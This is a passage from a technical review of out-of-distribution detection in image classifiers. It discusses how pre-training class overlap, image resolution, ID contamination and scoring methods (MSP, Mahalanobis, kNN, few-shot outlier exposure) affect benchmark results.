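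Caltech-101 is a fairer test because it consists of ordinary photographs. kNN still helped the self-supervised networks, raising MoCo v2's AUROC from 85.4% to 96.4%. It made almost no difference for the supervised networks and gave CLIP a modest gain, from 86.4% to 90.4%.

kNN was almost perfect on Food-101, which has no obvious resolution problem. But all Food-101 images show food, so a detector only has to separate food from other things, such as manhole covers. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) compared detection of images from outside the domain with detection of new classes within it, using narrow ID sets such as medical and satellite images. With frozen pre-trained features, kNN had an FPR@95 of 0.9% on images from outside the domain and 79.7% on new classes within it. They propose using kNN on frozen features only as a first filter, with a threshold that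 passes 99% of the training images, and detecting new classes within the domain with a second detector based on a classifier trained on the ID data.

Adaloglou and colleagues provide a further check with a very large CLIP network of 1.8 billion parameters. They compared scores on its frozen features with scores from a linear probe, always pairing ID and OOD images of similar quality:

| ID set and OOD set | Nearest neighbour | Relative Mahalanobis | Probe, MSP | Probe, energy |
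|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 96.3% | 94.1% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-O | 88.0% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet-1k, NINCO | 84.0% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 90.4% |

The nearest-neighbour (kNN) score came last in every row. Even MSP, the weakest of the scores computed from the probe, matched or beat it. kNN on frozen features is therefore good at detecting new kinds of image but mediocre at detecting new classes.

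With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, ViM had the best average of the twelve methods tested in Miyai and colleagues' appendix. It scored 100% on ImageNet-30 and about 90% on CIFAR-100 for all four ResNet-50s. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative because differences in blur cannot explain it.

### Sharp photographs and enlarged ones

The original finding about MSP may also partly reflect image quality. In the CIFAR experiments, the unfamiliar OOD sets are all low-resolution and the familiar ones are all sharp. DINO's failure on ImageNet-30 could therefore be due to the familiar classes or to the photographs being much sharper than the images used to train the new layer.

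An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021), avoided the mismatch by testing CIFAR-10 only against sets of similar resolution. It also left out ImageNet because the network had trained on it. But these choices removed the familiar images along with the quality cue. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them again would remove only the cue. Without that experiment, the best evidence comes from comparing ID sets.

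For ViT-S, the gap between supervised pre-training and DINO is much smaller when the ID images are ordinary photographs rather than enlarged CIFAR images. With MSP, it is 32.9 points for CIFAR-100 and 18.2 for CIFAR-10, but only 4.8 for Food-101 and 3.9 for Caltech-101. Most of the ViT-S gap therefore seems to depend on using enlarged ID images. MoCo v2, however, still trails the supervised ResNet-50 by 24.9 points on Food-101, nearly as much as on CIFAR-10, and by 12.2 on Caltech-101.

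Another control holds the ID set fixed at CIFAR-10 and varies the classes in the sharp photographs. The iNaturalist and SUN selections look like ImageNet but leave out its classes. AUROC with MSP:

| Pre-training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.8% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| BYOL | 86.0% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| SwAV | 81.1% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

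The clearest effect of familiarity in this table is that a network that learned labels for the OOD classes rejects them more reliably. Miyai and colleagues read their results somewhat differently, as a vulnerability of self-supervised networks to familiar data. SwAV and MoCo v2 do get worse on the familiar classes, but MoCo v2 already trails the supervised network by 11 to 14 points on photographs of classes it never saw, about half of its gap on ImageNet-30. BYOL does about as well on familiar classes as on unfamiliar ones, and it trails on ImageNet-30 mainly because the supervised network does so much better there.

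CLIP's poor results also depend heavily on the ID set. Miyai and colleagues count iNaturalist and SUN as familiar to CLIP, and with CIFAR-100 as ID, its ViT-B/16 reached only 71.7% on iNaturalist and 61.1% on SUN. Adaloglou and colleagues trained a linear probe on a CLIP ViT-B with ImageNet-1k as ID and got 95.7% and 90.0% on the same two datasets. They used the energy score instead of MSP, and ImageNet-1k has ten times as many classes, so the blur of CIFAR images is not the only possible explanation for the difference. Still, the CIFAR tests do not establish that linear-probed CLIP is unable to detect images of a kind it has seen.

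Full fine-tuning nearly closes the gap, even with enlarged images. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ImageNet-30 as OOD and MSP as the score, MoCo v2 rose from 69.4% to 93.0% and DINO from 80.0% to 99.1%, just below the supervised ViT-S at 99.4%. Fort and colleagues found a larger disadvantage for DINO after full fine-tuning, but with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. Miyai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning erases what the network had learned about the familiar classes. They did not test this, and updating every weight also adapts the features to enlarged images and pulls images of the same ID class closer together, either of which could improve detection without any forgetting.

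### Larger and newer networks

Supervised pre-training keeps its advantage in a test without the resolution problem. Adaloglou and colleagues tested networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k labels, with ImageNet-1k as the ID set and NINCO as the OOD set. Most NINCO classes are in ImageNet-21k, so the networks had learned labels for them. With the energy score, linear probes reached an AUROC of 95.4% on a ConvNeXt-B and 95.2% on a ViT-L, compared with 88.8% and 91.3% when the same architectures were fully fine-tuned.

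The best CLIP probe scored 90.4%, although its network was about six times the size of the ViT-L. This is consistent with labels for the OOD classes being helpful, but the supervised networks had also learned labels for the ID classes. Fine-tuning can still help on these images, as Müller and Hein found that it improved the Mahalanobis score on NINCO.

Self-supervised networks have improved too. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, trained linear probes on frozen features from the largest DINOv3 network they tested. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, MSP on an ordinary probe had an FPR@95 of 3.7% against CIFAR-100 and 3.2% against SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, it was 27.6% against SVHN. MSP is therefore no longer consistently weak on self-supervised networks. However, all these images are small,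 so the results don't show how DINOv3 would handle sharp photographs of familiar objects.

Marković and colleagues then replaced the ordinary layer with one that keeps track of its own uncertainty. It divides the class scores for a feature vector h by

s(h) = √(1 + q‖h‖² + hᵀΣh)

where Σ describes how uncertain the layer's weights still are after training and q is a small constant. Take the bat from the earlier example, with features (2, 0, 9) for ears, snout and wings. No cat or dog in the training set had wings, so the wing weights keep their initial variance of 1. If the other variances and q are close to zero, s is √(1 + 81), or about 9.1, and the bat's top score falls from 4 to 0.44. The cat's score stays near 4. MSP now responds to a feature that the ordinary layer ignores. On the three dataset pairs, this layer reduced FPR@95 to 1.6%, 0.8% and 17.9%.

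Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores using the features were usually among the best for probes on DINOv2 and CLIP. ViM was strong on the nearer OOD sets, and Mahalanobis++ was among the best on far-OOD sets for three of the four ID sets with DINOv2. They grouped their OOD sets by distance from the ID data, so their results do not show how the scores rank on familiar and unfamiliar classes separately.

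Miyai and colleagues left adapters and LoRA for future work, and none of these later experiments covers them. Both methods change the features by training small added modules while keeping the original weights frozen. It is hard to predict whether a detector used with either method would behave as it does after linear probing or after full fine-tuning. For MoCo v2 on ImageNet-30, the AUROCs in those two cases are 69.4% and 93.0%.

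## Whether the gains come from having seen the test classes

Many of the best results for pre-trained networks come from tests on classes that were also in the pre-training data. Hendrycks and colleagues objected to this in the 2022 version of their paper. They read two teams, including Fort and colleagues, as suggesting that Vision Transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k could make OOD detection trivial. Both teams had tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 share classes, it remained unclear how well such networks detect classes they have never seen.

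An AUROC of 96% may be accurate for dogs and trucks but still be a poor guide to how the same detector would handle an animal missing from ImageNet-21k. Whether familiarity produced the high score is a separate question. Fort and colleagues' networks had the same class overlap but differed widely in AUROC, and in Miyai and colleagues' linear-probing tests, some networks did worse on familiar classes than on unfamiliar ones.

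### The Species dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues built the Species dataset to remove the overlap between test and pre-training classes. Its images come from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify photographs of wildlife. The dataset covers 1,316 species in ten broad groups, and none of the species is an ImageNet-21k class. Vision Transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were far from solving OOD detection on these images.

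Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some Species images contain ID objects, which makes that result hard to interpret. ImageNet-21k includes the ImageNet-1k classes, so these images are not OOD for a network with ImageNet-21k labels either. For one strong detector, over 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained an ID object.

Much of the overlap also remains in Species. ImageNet-21k has a class for tapirs, though not one specifically for the Central American tapir. When Bitterwolf and colleagues reused 35 Species classes in their test set, NINCO, they compared each with ImageNet-21k and counted 32 as overlapping. Usually the match was a broader class, such as octopus, newt or dolphin, and for three of the 32 it was unclear or very broad. A network can therefore have trained on many pictures of newts without a label for the marbled newt.

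### Test images from the pre-training set

Several OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k come from the rest of ImageNet-21k. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) points out that most work on OOD detection uses small datasets that are easy to detect because they look unlike the training images, which is a good reason to use ImageNet-21k instead. But a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k may have trained on the same photographs it is supposed to flag as OOD.

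| Test set | Size | Basis for selection | Share of contaminated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images | High confidence from a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Random choice of non-ID classes | 32.1% |
| C-OOD benchmark | Subsets of a pool of 12,563 classes | Difficulty for the network under test | 38.2% |
| SSB-hard | About 1,000 classes | Closeness to ID classes in WordNet | 41.6% |
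| SSB-easy | About 1,000 classes | Distance from ID classes in WordNet | 53.4% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 images, 637 classes | No semantic overlap with ID classes | – |

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) describes a C-OOD pool built from ImageNet-21k. The pool excludes every ImageNet-1k class and any class above or below one of them in WordNet. For example, "bear" is excluded because "brown bear" is an ID class. The pool includes 200 random images from each remaining class that has enough of them, some for estimating how hard the class is for a given network and the others for testing.

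This filtering still missed many ID objects, partly because the WordNet tree does not reliably reflect what the photographs show. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of "police dog", which has no parent or child among the other dog classes, although most of its pictures show German shepherds.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) warn in *ICONIC-444* that scores on ImageNet-OOD may be inflated for networks that have already seen similar images. They see the same risk in CUB-200 (bird photographs) and Stanford Cars. Researchers often hold out some classes from these two sets as OOD. Because the sets are small, they often start the classifier from a network that has already trained on the birds and cars in ImageNet.

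*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) continues this practice, using a filtered ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k) as OOD data for both ImageNet-1k and the smaller object dataset Pascal VOC. The filter deals with contamination by removing classes that overlap with the ID sets, but the network may still have seen the remaining classes in pre-training.

### Checking NINCO against ImageNet-21k

NINCO is a better test of the objection, because only one of its 64 classes, bagpipe, uses ImageNet-21k images. Its classes include 35 from Species, ten that the researchers collected from websites such as Flickr, seven from Food-101 and smaller numbers from other datasets.

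An ImageNet-1k class can have several names, and Bitterwolf and colleagues rejected an OOD class if it matched any of them. For example, one ID class is called both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The second name refers only to the Bornean species, but the first also covers the Sumatran orangutan, so they could not use the Sumatran species as an OOD class. They could use the northern elephant seal because the ID class "sea lion" does not include it.

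They then checked every image and removed any that showed even part of an ID object, as well as doubtful cases. To help them remember the 1,000 ID classes, a program displayed a Vision Transformer's top five predictions beside each image. This may slightly favour Vision Transformers, since the researchers were more likely to miss an ID object that the network had missed. Such an image would stay in the test set, and the network's rejection of it would count as correct.

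To measure class overlap, they ran a Vision Transformer with ImageNet-21k labels on the images in each NINCO class and looked at the eight labels it predicted most often. They found a match for 55 of the 64 classes, though some matches are loose, such as "microorganism" for a cyanobacterium. The nine classes without a match include chicken quesadillas, cupcakes, waffles, fireworks, high heels and the mbira, a thumb piano.

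### Comparing the gains

The split lets us estimate the effect of familiarity using difference in differences. Pre-training can improve a detector for many reasons, and the gain on the nine unmatched classes shows how much it helps when ImageNet-21k has no label for the OOD class. If familiarity also helps, the gain on the other 55 classes should be larger, and the difference between the two gains is an estimate of familiarity's effect. The estimate is sound only if both groups would have gained equally without the overlap.

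With MSP as the score, a ViT-B-384 Vision Transformer had a mean FPR@95 of 70.0% on the nine unmatched classes when trained only on ImageNet-1k and 56.5% when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a gain of 13.5 points. On the 55 overlapping classes, FPR@95 fell from 69.4% to 51.1%, a gain of 18.3 points, which is 4.8 points more than on the unmatched classes.

The detailed results of Bitterwolf and colleagues allow the same calculation for seven pairs of networks. The table shows by how many points pre-training lowered the mean FPR@95. A negative number means the pre-trained version did worse.

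| Network | MSP, no overlap | MSP, overlap | Mahalanobis, no overlap | Mahalanobis, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT3-B-384 | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| DeiT3-B-224 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| BiT | 4.5 | 12.1 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
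| **Mean** | **7.1** | **13.9** | **21.2** | **13.5** |

With MSP, every network gained more on the overlapping classes, by 6.8 points on average. With the Mahalanobis score, six of the seven gained less on them, and the average gain was 7.8 points smaller. With relative Mahalanobis, the average gains were almost equal, at 13.9 points without overlap and 13.3 with it.

This pattern is strange if familiarity is the cause, because the Mahalanobis score is computed directly from the features and should be better placed than MSP to benefit from what the network learned about the OOD classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups, which is a fair reading of the table as a whole but fits the ViT less well. With the Mahalanobis score, the ViT was the best detector in their study, and its gain was 8.9 points larger on the overlapping classes.

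Nine classes are too few for a precise estimate. With the pre-trained ViT and the Mahalanobis score, FPR@95 was 0% on rosybells, a flowering plant, and 79.8% on high heels. The standard error of the mean over the nine classes is roughly 10 points. Comparing two networks on the same classes removes some of this variation, but all seven rows of the table use these nine classes, so if the classes are unusual, all seven results will be off in a similar way.

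There are signs that the nine classes are unusual. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", by comparing them with the names of the ID classes, without any ImageNet training. When the two CLIP networks in the study were used this way as detectors, their FPR@95 was between 13 and 26 points lower on the nine classes than on the other 55. Overlap with ImageNet-21k cannot explain that difference. For the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1k, FPR@95 was 11 points higher on the nine classes with MSP, but 7.5 points lower with the Mahalanobis score. Which group is harder therefore depends on the score even before any ImageNet-21k pre-training, and the same cause may explain why the two scores give different results for the gains.

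Pre-training also raised accuracy on the ID classes by 0.5 to 4.9 points. The higher accuracy could affect the two groups differently, particularly with MSP. EfficientNetV2-M, the pair with the smallest accuracy difference, has almost no excess gain with MSP, but SwinV2, with a difference of only 1.7 points, has by far the largest.

In two further comparisons, accuracy changes less, rising by under a point. Both start with a CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k and add an intermediate stage of training on ImageNet-12k, a subset of ImageNet-21k without its smallest classes. With MSP, one network gained 12.1 points on test classes without overlap and 11.6 on those with it, while the other gained 9.8 and 17.0. With the Mahalanobis score, both improved by more than 11 points on the nine classes and got slightly worse on the 55.

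The gains on the nine classes are better evidence than the differences between groups. Pre-training improved the Mahalanobis score on them in all seven pairs and MSP in six. For the ViT with the Mahalanobis score, FPR@95 fell from 56.6% to 31.7% on classes for which Bitterwolf's team found no ImageNet-21k label. Even if familiarity explained the whole excess on the other classes, about three quarters of the ViT's overall gain would remain. The main qualification is that classes without a label may still appear in the pre-training images, since pictures of breakfast tables or parties may well contain waffles and cupcakes.

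### More images without better detection

Networks pre-trained on the largest collections often aren't the best detectors, which suggests that having seen the OOD classes is not enough. Müller and Hein found that CLIP pre-training, which uses hundreds of millions of web images, in many cases improved detection at most slightly over training on ImageNet-1k alone.

The NINCO study also compared two versions of an EfficientNet, one trained only on ImageNet-1k and the other also trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. The additional data raised accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8%, but the lowest FPR@95 achieved by any score also rose, from 53.7% to 55.7%. With the Mahalanobis score, FPR@95 rose from 68.1% to 87.4%. The training method may be partly responsible. It uses an ImageNet classifier to label the extra images, so a photograph of a fur seal could be labeled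 as a sea lion. Training on such labels would teach the network to ignore the differences a detector needs to tell the two animals apart.

Labels for the OOD classes may therefore matter more than images of them. A result from Müller and Hein seems to support this. Among ImageNet-21k networks with larger weight decay and a small fine-tuning learning rate, those with higher accuracy on the pre-training classes had lower FPR@95 on NINCO (rank correlation −0.72). On this account, a network that has learned the ImageNet-21k classes well is better at flagging them as OOD.

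But general feature quality would explain the correlation just as well. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1k had no labels for any of the OOD classes, yet maximum logit's performance on NINCO also correlated with their ID accuracy, at 0.88.

### Removing the classes from 3D pre-training

A more direct approach is to delete the test classes from the pre-training data and retrain. *OpenPatch* (Rabino, Alliegro and colleagues, 2023) did this for 3D objects represented as point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface).

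OpenPatch uses a network pre-trained on 47,000 objects in 1,156 classes from Objaverse, a collection of 3D models from the internet, without fine-tuning it. The ID examples were clean synthetic models, and the test objects were scans of real ones. The method divides an object into patches and finds the most similar ID patch for each. An object counts as OOD if its patches are far from their matches, or if the matches come from many different classes. A chair-like object with one part resembling a table and another resembling a bed would therefore seem more likely to be OOD, even if each part were ordinary.

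For the ablation, they removed every pre-training class that was the same as, or semantically related to, an ID or OOD class in the test. The results are averages over two choices of ID classes:

| Score | AUROC, full pre-training | AUROC, related classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPatch | 72.0% | 67.1% |
| EVM | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.3% | 62.1% |

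Like the Mahalanobis score, the extreme value machine (EVM) measures how well an object fits each ID class, but it uses a different probability distribution.

Rabino and colleagues attribute most of OpenPatch's decline to the smaller pre-training set. That may be right, but they did not train a control network with the same number of randomly chosen objects removed, so the ablation cannot separate the effect of a smaller set from the effect of removing the test classes. The ablation also removed classes related to the ID set. A network pre-trained without chairs may represent the ID chairs poorly, which could hurt detection even if familiarity with the OOD classes had no effect.

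Neither explanation accounts for the two scores that improved. If less data or less familiarity simply made the features worse, the nearest-neighbour score should not have risen by almost 5 points. OpenPatch's AUROC also fell unevenly, by 1.1 points with one set of ID classes and 8.7 with the other, although both tests used the same new network. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs, since each condition has only one reported result.

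The ablation undermines a common defence of overlapping benchmarks. Rabino and colleagues argue that class overlap matters little in their comparison because every method uses the same pre-trained network and so shares any unfair advantage. OpenPatch stayed in first place, but EVM dropped from second to last. Methods evidently differ in how much they depend on the pre-training classes, and a comparison that looks fair can still produce a ranking that changes when those classes are removed.

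The image ablation by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika has the same difficulty. They removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, which they used as both an ID set and an OOD set, from ImageNet-1k. This also removed about 15% of the data, and without a control of equal size, the effect of removing related classes can't be separated from the effect of pre-training on less data.

### New photographs from a sorting machine

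Another way to reduce familiarity is to collect images that no existing network can have trained on. ICONIC-444 contains over 3.1 million such images in 444 classes. Krumpl and colleagues took them with a prototype industrial sorting machine, which drops small objects past a camera against a blue background. Each image shows a different physical object. They photographed one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so ID contamination should also be rare.

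The four ID tasks range from seven classes of almond to 324 classes of food. One task is to distinguish 12 varieties of wheat. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show things such as glass and stones.

Feature-based scores outperformed MSP here too. Averaged over the four tasks and two small networks, FPR@95 on near-OOD images was 68.8% with MSP, 48.2% with the Mahalanobis score and 45.4% with ViM. The advantage of feature-based scores therefore doesn't depend on test images that come from ImageNet. GRAM, which checks for unusual patterns in the intermediate layers, was the best method overall at 35.7%, but on the almond task it still classified 57.6% of cigarette butts as ID.

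Larger networks, including CLIP, had no clear advantage on these images. Much of their usual lead may come from familiar test data, or features learned from ordinary photographs may be of little use for telling grains of wheat apart. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

ICONIC-444 rules out repeated photographs more convincingly than it does familiar classes. A network pre-trained on web images has probably seen everyday objects such as peanuts, coins and cigarette butts, though probably not photographed in mid-air against a blue background. Krumpl and colleagues also include an "extreme" OOD category with pictures from ImageNet and iNaturalist, which are familiar to many networks. The wheat varieties are probably the least familiar part of the dataset.

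### Two faults with the opposite effect

Class overlap, if it matters, makes a pre-trained detector look better than it would be on new classes. ID contamination, the presence of in-distribution objects in OOD test images, makes detectors look worse, especially good ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it. A Vision Transformer recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet-1k class, and the test counted its resulting high confidence as an error. A ResNet-50 missed the pole, and the test counted its low confidence as correct.

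Removing contaminated images from a sample of Species lowered a Vision Transformer's FPR@95 by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. For Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was.

Test sets such as SSB-hard have both problems for a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. One problem raises the measured FPR@95 and the other lowers it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, so a published figure on such a set could be too high or too low.

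Leaving an OOD class in the detector's own reference data is a different mistake from overlap with the pre-training classes, and it can be much more damaging. In the audit in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, it lowered AUROC from 91.1% to 32.6%. AUROC can fall below 50% here because the detector has been given examples of the class as in-distribution data. The result looks like a failure of the features, but the remedy is to correct the reference data. Overlap with the pre-training classes is harder to notice because it may only raise the score.

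### When overlap is unfair

Whether overlap between the test and pre-training classes is a problem depends on what the test result is meant to predict. A food producer who wants to catch glass, stones and plastic among almonds knows roughly what the foreign objects will be. If a network saw thousands of pieces of glass during pre-training, that is a good reason to use it, and a test without glass would underestimate how well it works.

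Testing a detector on classes from its pre-training data would mislead a biologist looking for undiscovered bacteria, because the detector must find things that nobody could have put in that data. Fort and colleagues avoided this problem in their DNA test by keeping all 60 OOD classes out of pre-training.

Most applications fall somewhere in between. Let q be the share of OOD inputs that come from familiar classes. The overall false positive rate is then

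FPR = q × (FPR on familiar classes) + (1 − q) × (FPR on unfamiliar classes)

With MSP, the pre-trained SwinV2 had an FPR@95 of 48.6% on the overlapping NINCO classes and 66.3% on the others. In NINCO, q is 55/64, which gives an overall rate of 51.1%. If only one in five OOD inputs came from a familiar class, the rate would be 62.8%. These figures assume that the whole difference between the groups comes from familiarity, although some of it is probably due to difficulty. Still, a benchmark should report the two groups separately so that users can apply their own estimate of q.

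Overlap also makes it unfair to compare a pre-trained network with one trained from scratch and credit the difference to a better architecture or score. The pre-trained network had extra information about the test classes, even if that information didn't affect its results. The same problem arises when comparing two pre-training sets, unless the goal is to choose the more useful one.

Test classes can seldom be kept strictly separate from the pre-training classes of CLIP and other web-scale networks, because these networks' training data have no class list. A class that is new today may also be in next year's training data.

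### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would change which OOD classes the network has seen and keep everything else the same. Researchers could start with the 55 overlapping NINCO classes, leave out bagpipe, whose images come from ImageNet-21k, and divide the other 54 at random into two groups, A and B. Classes that match the same pre-training class would have to stay in the same group. For example, the California two-spot octopus and the ruby octopus both match "octopus".

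They would then pre-train two networks on ImageNet-21k. Network 1 would train without the classes that match group A, and network 2 without those that match group B. Both would keep all the ID classes and have the same number of images. After identical fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, each network would face both groups. If F₁(A) is the FPR@95 of network 1 on group A, and so on, the effect of familiarity is

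½ × [(F₁(A) − F₂(A)) + (F₂(B) − F₁(B))]

Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 (never saw A) | 40% | 20% |
| Network 2 (never saw B) | 32% | 26% |

The effect would be ½ × (8 + 6), or 7 points. Group A is harder than group B, but this does not affect the result because each subtraction compares two networks on the same images. The result also would not change if one network were slightly better in general. If network 2's FPR@95 were two points lower on both groups, the first difference would grow by two points and the second would shrink by two, so the average would still be 7.

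Removing the classes properly would be the hardest part. The researchers would have to search the images as well as the labels, since some octopuses may have a broader label such as "animal" and others may appear in the background of a seafood market. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several random divisions, because 27 classes can still vary a lot.

A third network could be trained on all the images, but with broader labels for the matching classes, such as "animal" instead of "octopus". Comparing it with the other two would separate the effect of training on octopus images from the effect of training on the specific label. It would be worth testing all three networks with both linear probing and full fine-tuning, and with both MSP and the Mahalanobis score, since the NINCO results for those two scores support opposite conclusions.

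## Knowledge of OOD classes that detectors leave unused

Galápagos fur seals are one of the hardest classes in NINCO. The best detector in the study by Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. It accepted 98% of the fur seal photographs as ID, often confusing them with sea lions, an ImageNet-1k class. But ImageNet-21k has a fur seal class, and a Vision Transformer that still had its ImageNet-21k labels classified 92% of the same photographs as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

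The detector also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders (as barn spiders), 84% of doughnuts (as bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas (as burritos).

The fur seal result has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have erased the difference between fur seals and sea lions from the features, since classifying ImageNet-1k does not require it. Or the features may still contain the difference, but the Mahalanobis score gives it too little weight. A better score would help only in the second case. The 98% and 92% figures cannot show which explanation is correct, because they come from networks with different weights.

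### Measuring what a detector misses

Li and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure with what they call an oracle, the linear classifier described earlier, which is trained on both ID and OOD features. Its AUROC on held-out images estimates how much usable information the features contain.

They also run the Mahalanobis score twice, once on all the feature directions and once on the directions that work best for the OOD set in question. The shortfall of the ordinary score from a perfect AUROC then has three parts:

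Indistinguishable features = 100% − AUROC of the oracle

Irrelevant features = AUROC of Mahalanobis on the best directions − AUROC of Mahalanobis on all directions

Other error = AUROC of the oracle − AUROC of Mahalanobis on the best directions

If the ordinary Mahalanobis score reached 75%, the version with the best directions 88% and the oracle 92%, then of the 25 points of error, 8 would come from indistinguishable features, 13 from irrelevant features and 4 from other causes. If fine-tuning had erased what distinguishes a fur seal, most of the error on fur seals would come from indistinguishable features. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not run this test.

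For networks trained on ImageNet-1k, irrelevant features explain a large part of the error on iNaturalist and Textures as well as on ImageNet-OOD. Errors from irrelevant features and from indistinguishable features both persist in larger networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features shrinks extremely slowly, and it accounts for the shortfall of more than 5 points mentioned earlier for DINOv2 ViT-G/14. Irrelevant features still account for much of the gap between the best ordinary score and the oracle. Pre-training on more data therefore gives the features more information about OOD classes, but the standard scores still don't capture it well.

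The oracle probably overstates what a practical detector could recover. Li and colleagues train a new oracle for each OOD set, so it can use any difference between the two collections of images, including the close-up framing of Textures. A practical detector has to use the same score for every kind of OOD input.

Some knowledge of the OOD classes seems to reach the classifier's output. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, plotting MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD against accuracy on ImageNet-1k. AUROC jumped for the best Vision Transformers and ConvNeXts, although their accuracy hardly changed. These networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which is also the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, and Li and colleagues attribute the jump to this overlap. The overlap may be the main cause, but part of the jump could come from better features in general, because on NINCO, ImageNet-21k pre-training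 also helped with classes for which Bitterwolf and colleagues found no ImageNet-21k label.

### A few pictures of each OOD class

A detector can use much more of what the features contain if it has even one example of each OOD class. Fort and colleagues call this few-shot outlier exposure. They take feature vectors from a pre-trained network and train a small classifier on them, with K outputs for the ID classes and O more for the OOD classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, that makes 110 outputs. The score is the total probability of the ID classes:

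S(x) = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K

This removes the forced choice that limits MSP. If the classifier gives an image of a dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and splits the remaining 0.1 among the CIFAR-100 classes, the score is 0.1 regardless of the split.

One picture per OOD class would have almost no influence on training beside 500 pictures per ID class, so Fort and colleagues repeat the OOD pictures by a factor of

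(number of ID images ÷ number of OOD images) × (O ÷ K)

With 50,000 ID images and ten OOD images, the factor is 5,000 × 0.1 = 500, which gives every class the same weight. The network is a hybrid of a ResNet and a Vision Transformer with ImageNet-21k pre-training. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10:

| Pictures per OOD class | Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 |
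|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

Without any OOD pictures, the Mahalanobis score on the same fine-tuned network had an AUROC of 96.2%. Using ten pictures, one for each CIFAR-10 class, cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%. So even after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the features contained information about the CIFAR-10 classes that the Mahalanobis score did not use.

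Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained features were much less useful. Even with ten pictures per class, they performed slightly worse than the fine-tuned network did with none. Fort and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning gathers each class into a tight cluster, so a single picture is enough to locate it. After fine-tuning, putting all the OOD pictures into one extra class also worked nearly as well as giving each OOD class its own output, whereas separate labels helped more without fine-tuning.

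Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment with DNA, using a classifier with one hidden layer. Ten sequences from each new class of bacteria raised AUROC from about 77% to 86%, though none of those classes had been in the pre-training data. Examples can help a detector even with unfamiliar classes, so the CIFAR result alone is not evidence that class overlap matters.

In all these experiments, the test images come from the same classes as the example pictures, so the task is ordinary classification with very few training examples. Like the oracle, the results show what the features contain, but they do not show whether the detector would flag a class that nobody had thought of. Fort and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which a team that regularly retrains its classifier could add each outlier it discovers so that the classifier catches similar inputs next time.

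### Names instead of pictures

CLIP's zero-shot classifier compares an image with the names of the classes, so a detector can add an OOD class by name, without collecting pictures of it.

Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the ID classes and the OOD classes, applied a softmax to the similarities, and again used the total ID probability as the score:

| ID set | OOD set | Added names | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC with added names |
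|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | The ten CIFAR-10 classes | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | The hundred CIFAR-100 classes | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | "number" | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | "number" | 96.9% | 99.9% |

The first two rows use the same 110 names, so swapping the ID and OOD sets only changes each score from p to 1 − p, and AUROC must stay the same. The rows therefore don't independently confirm each other.

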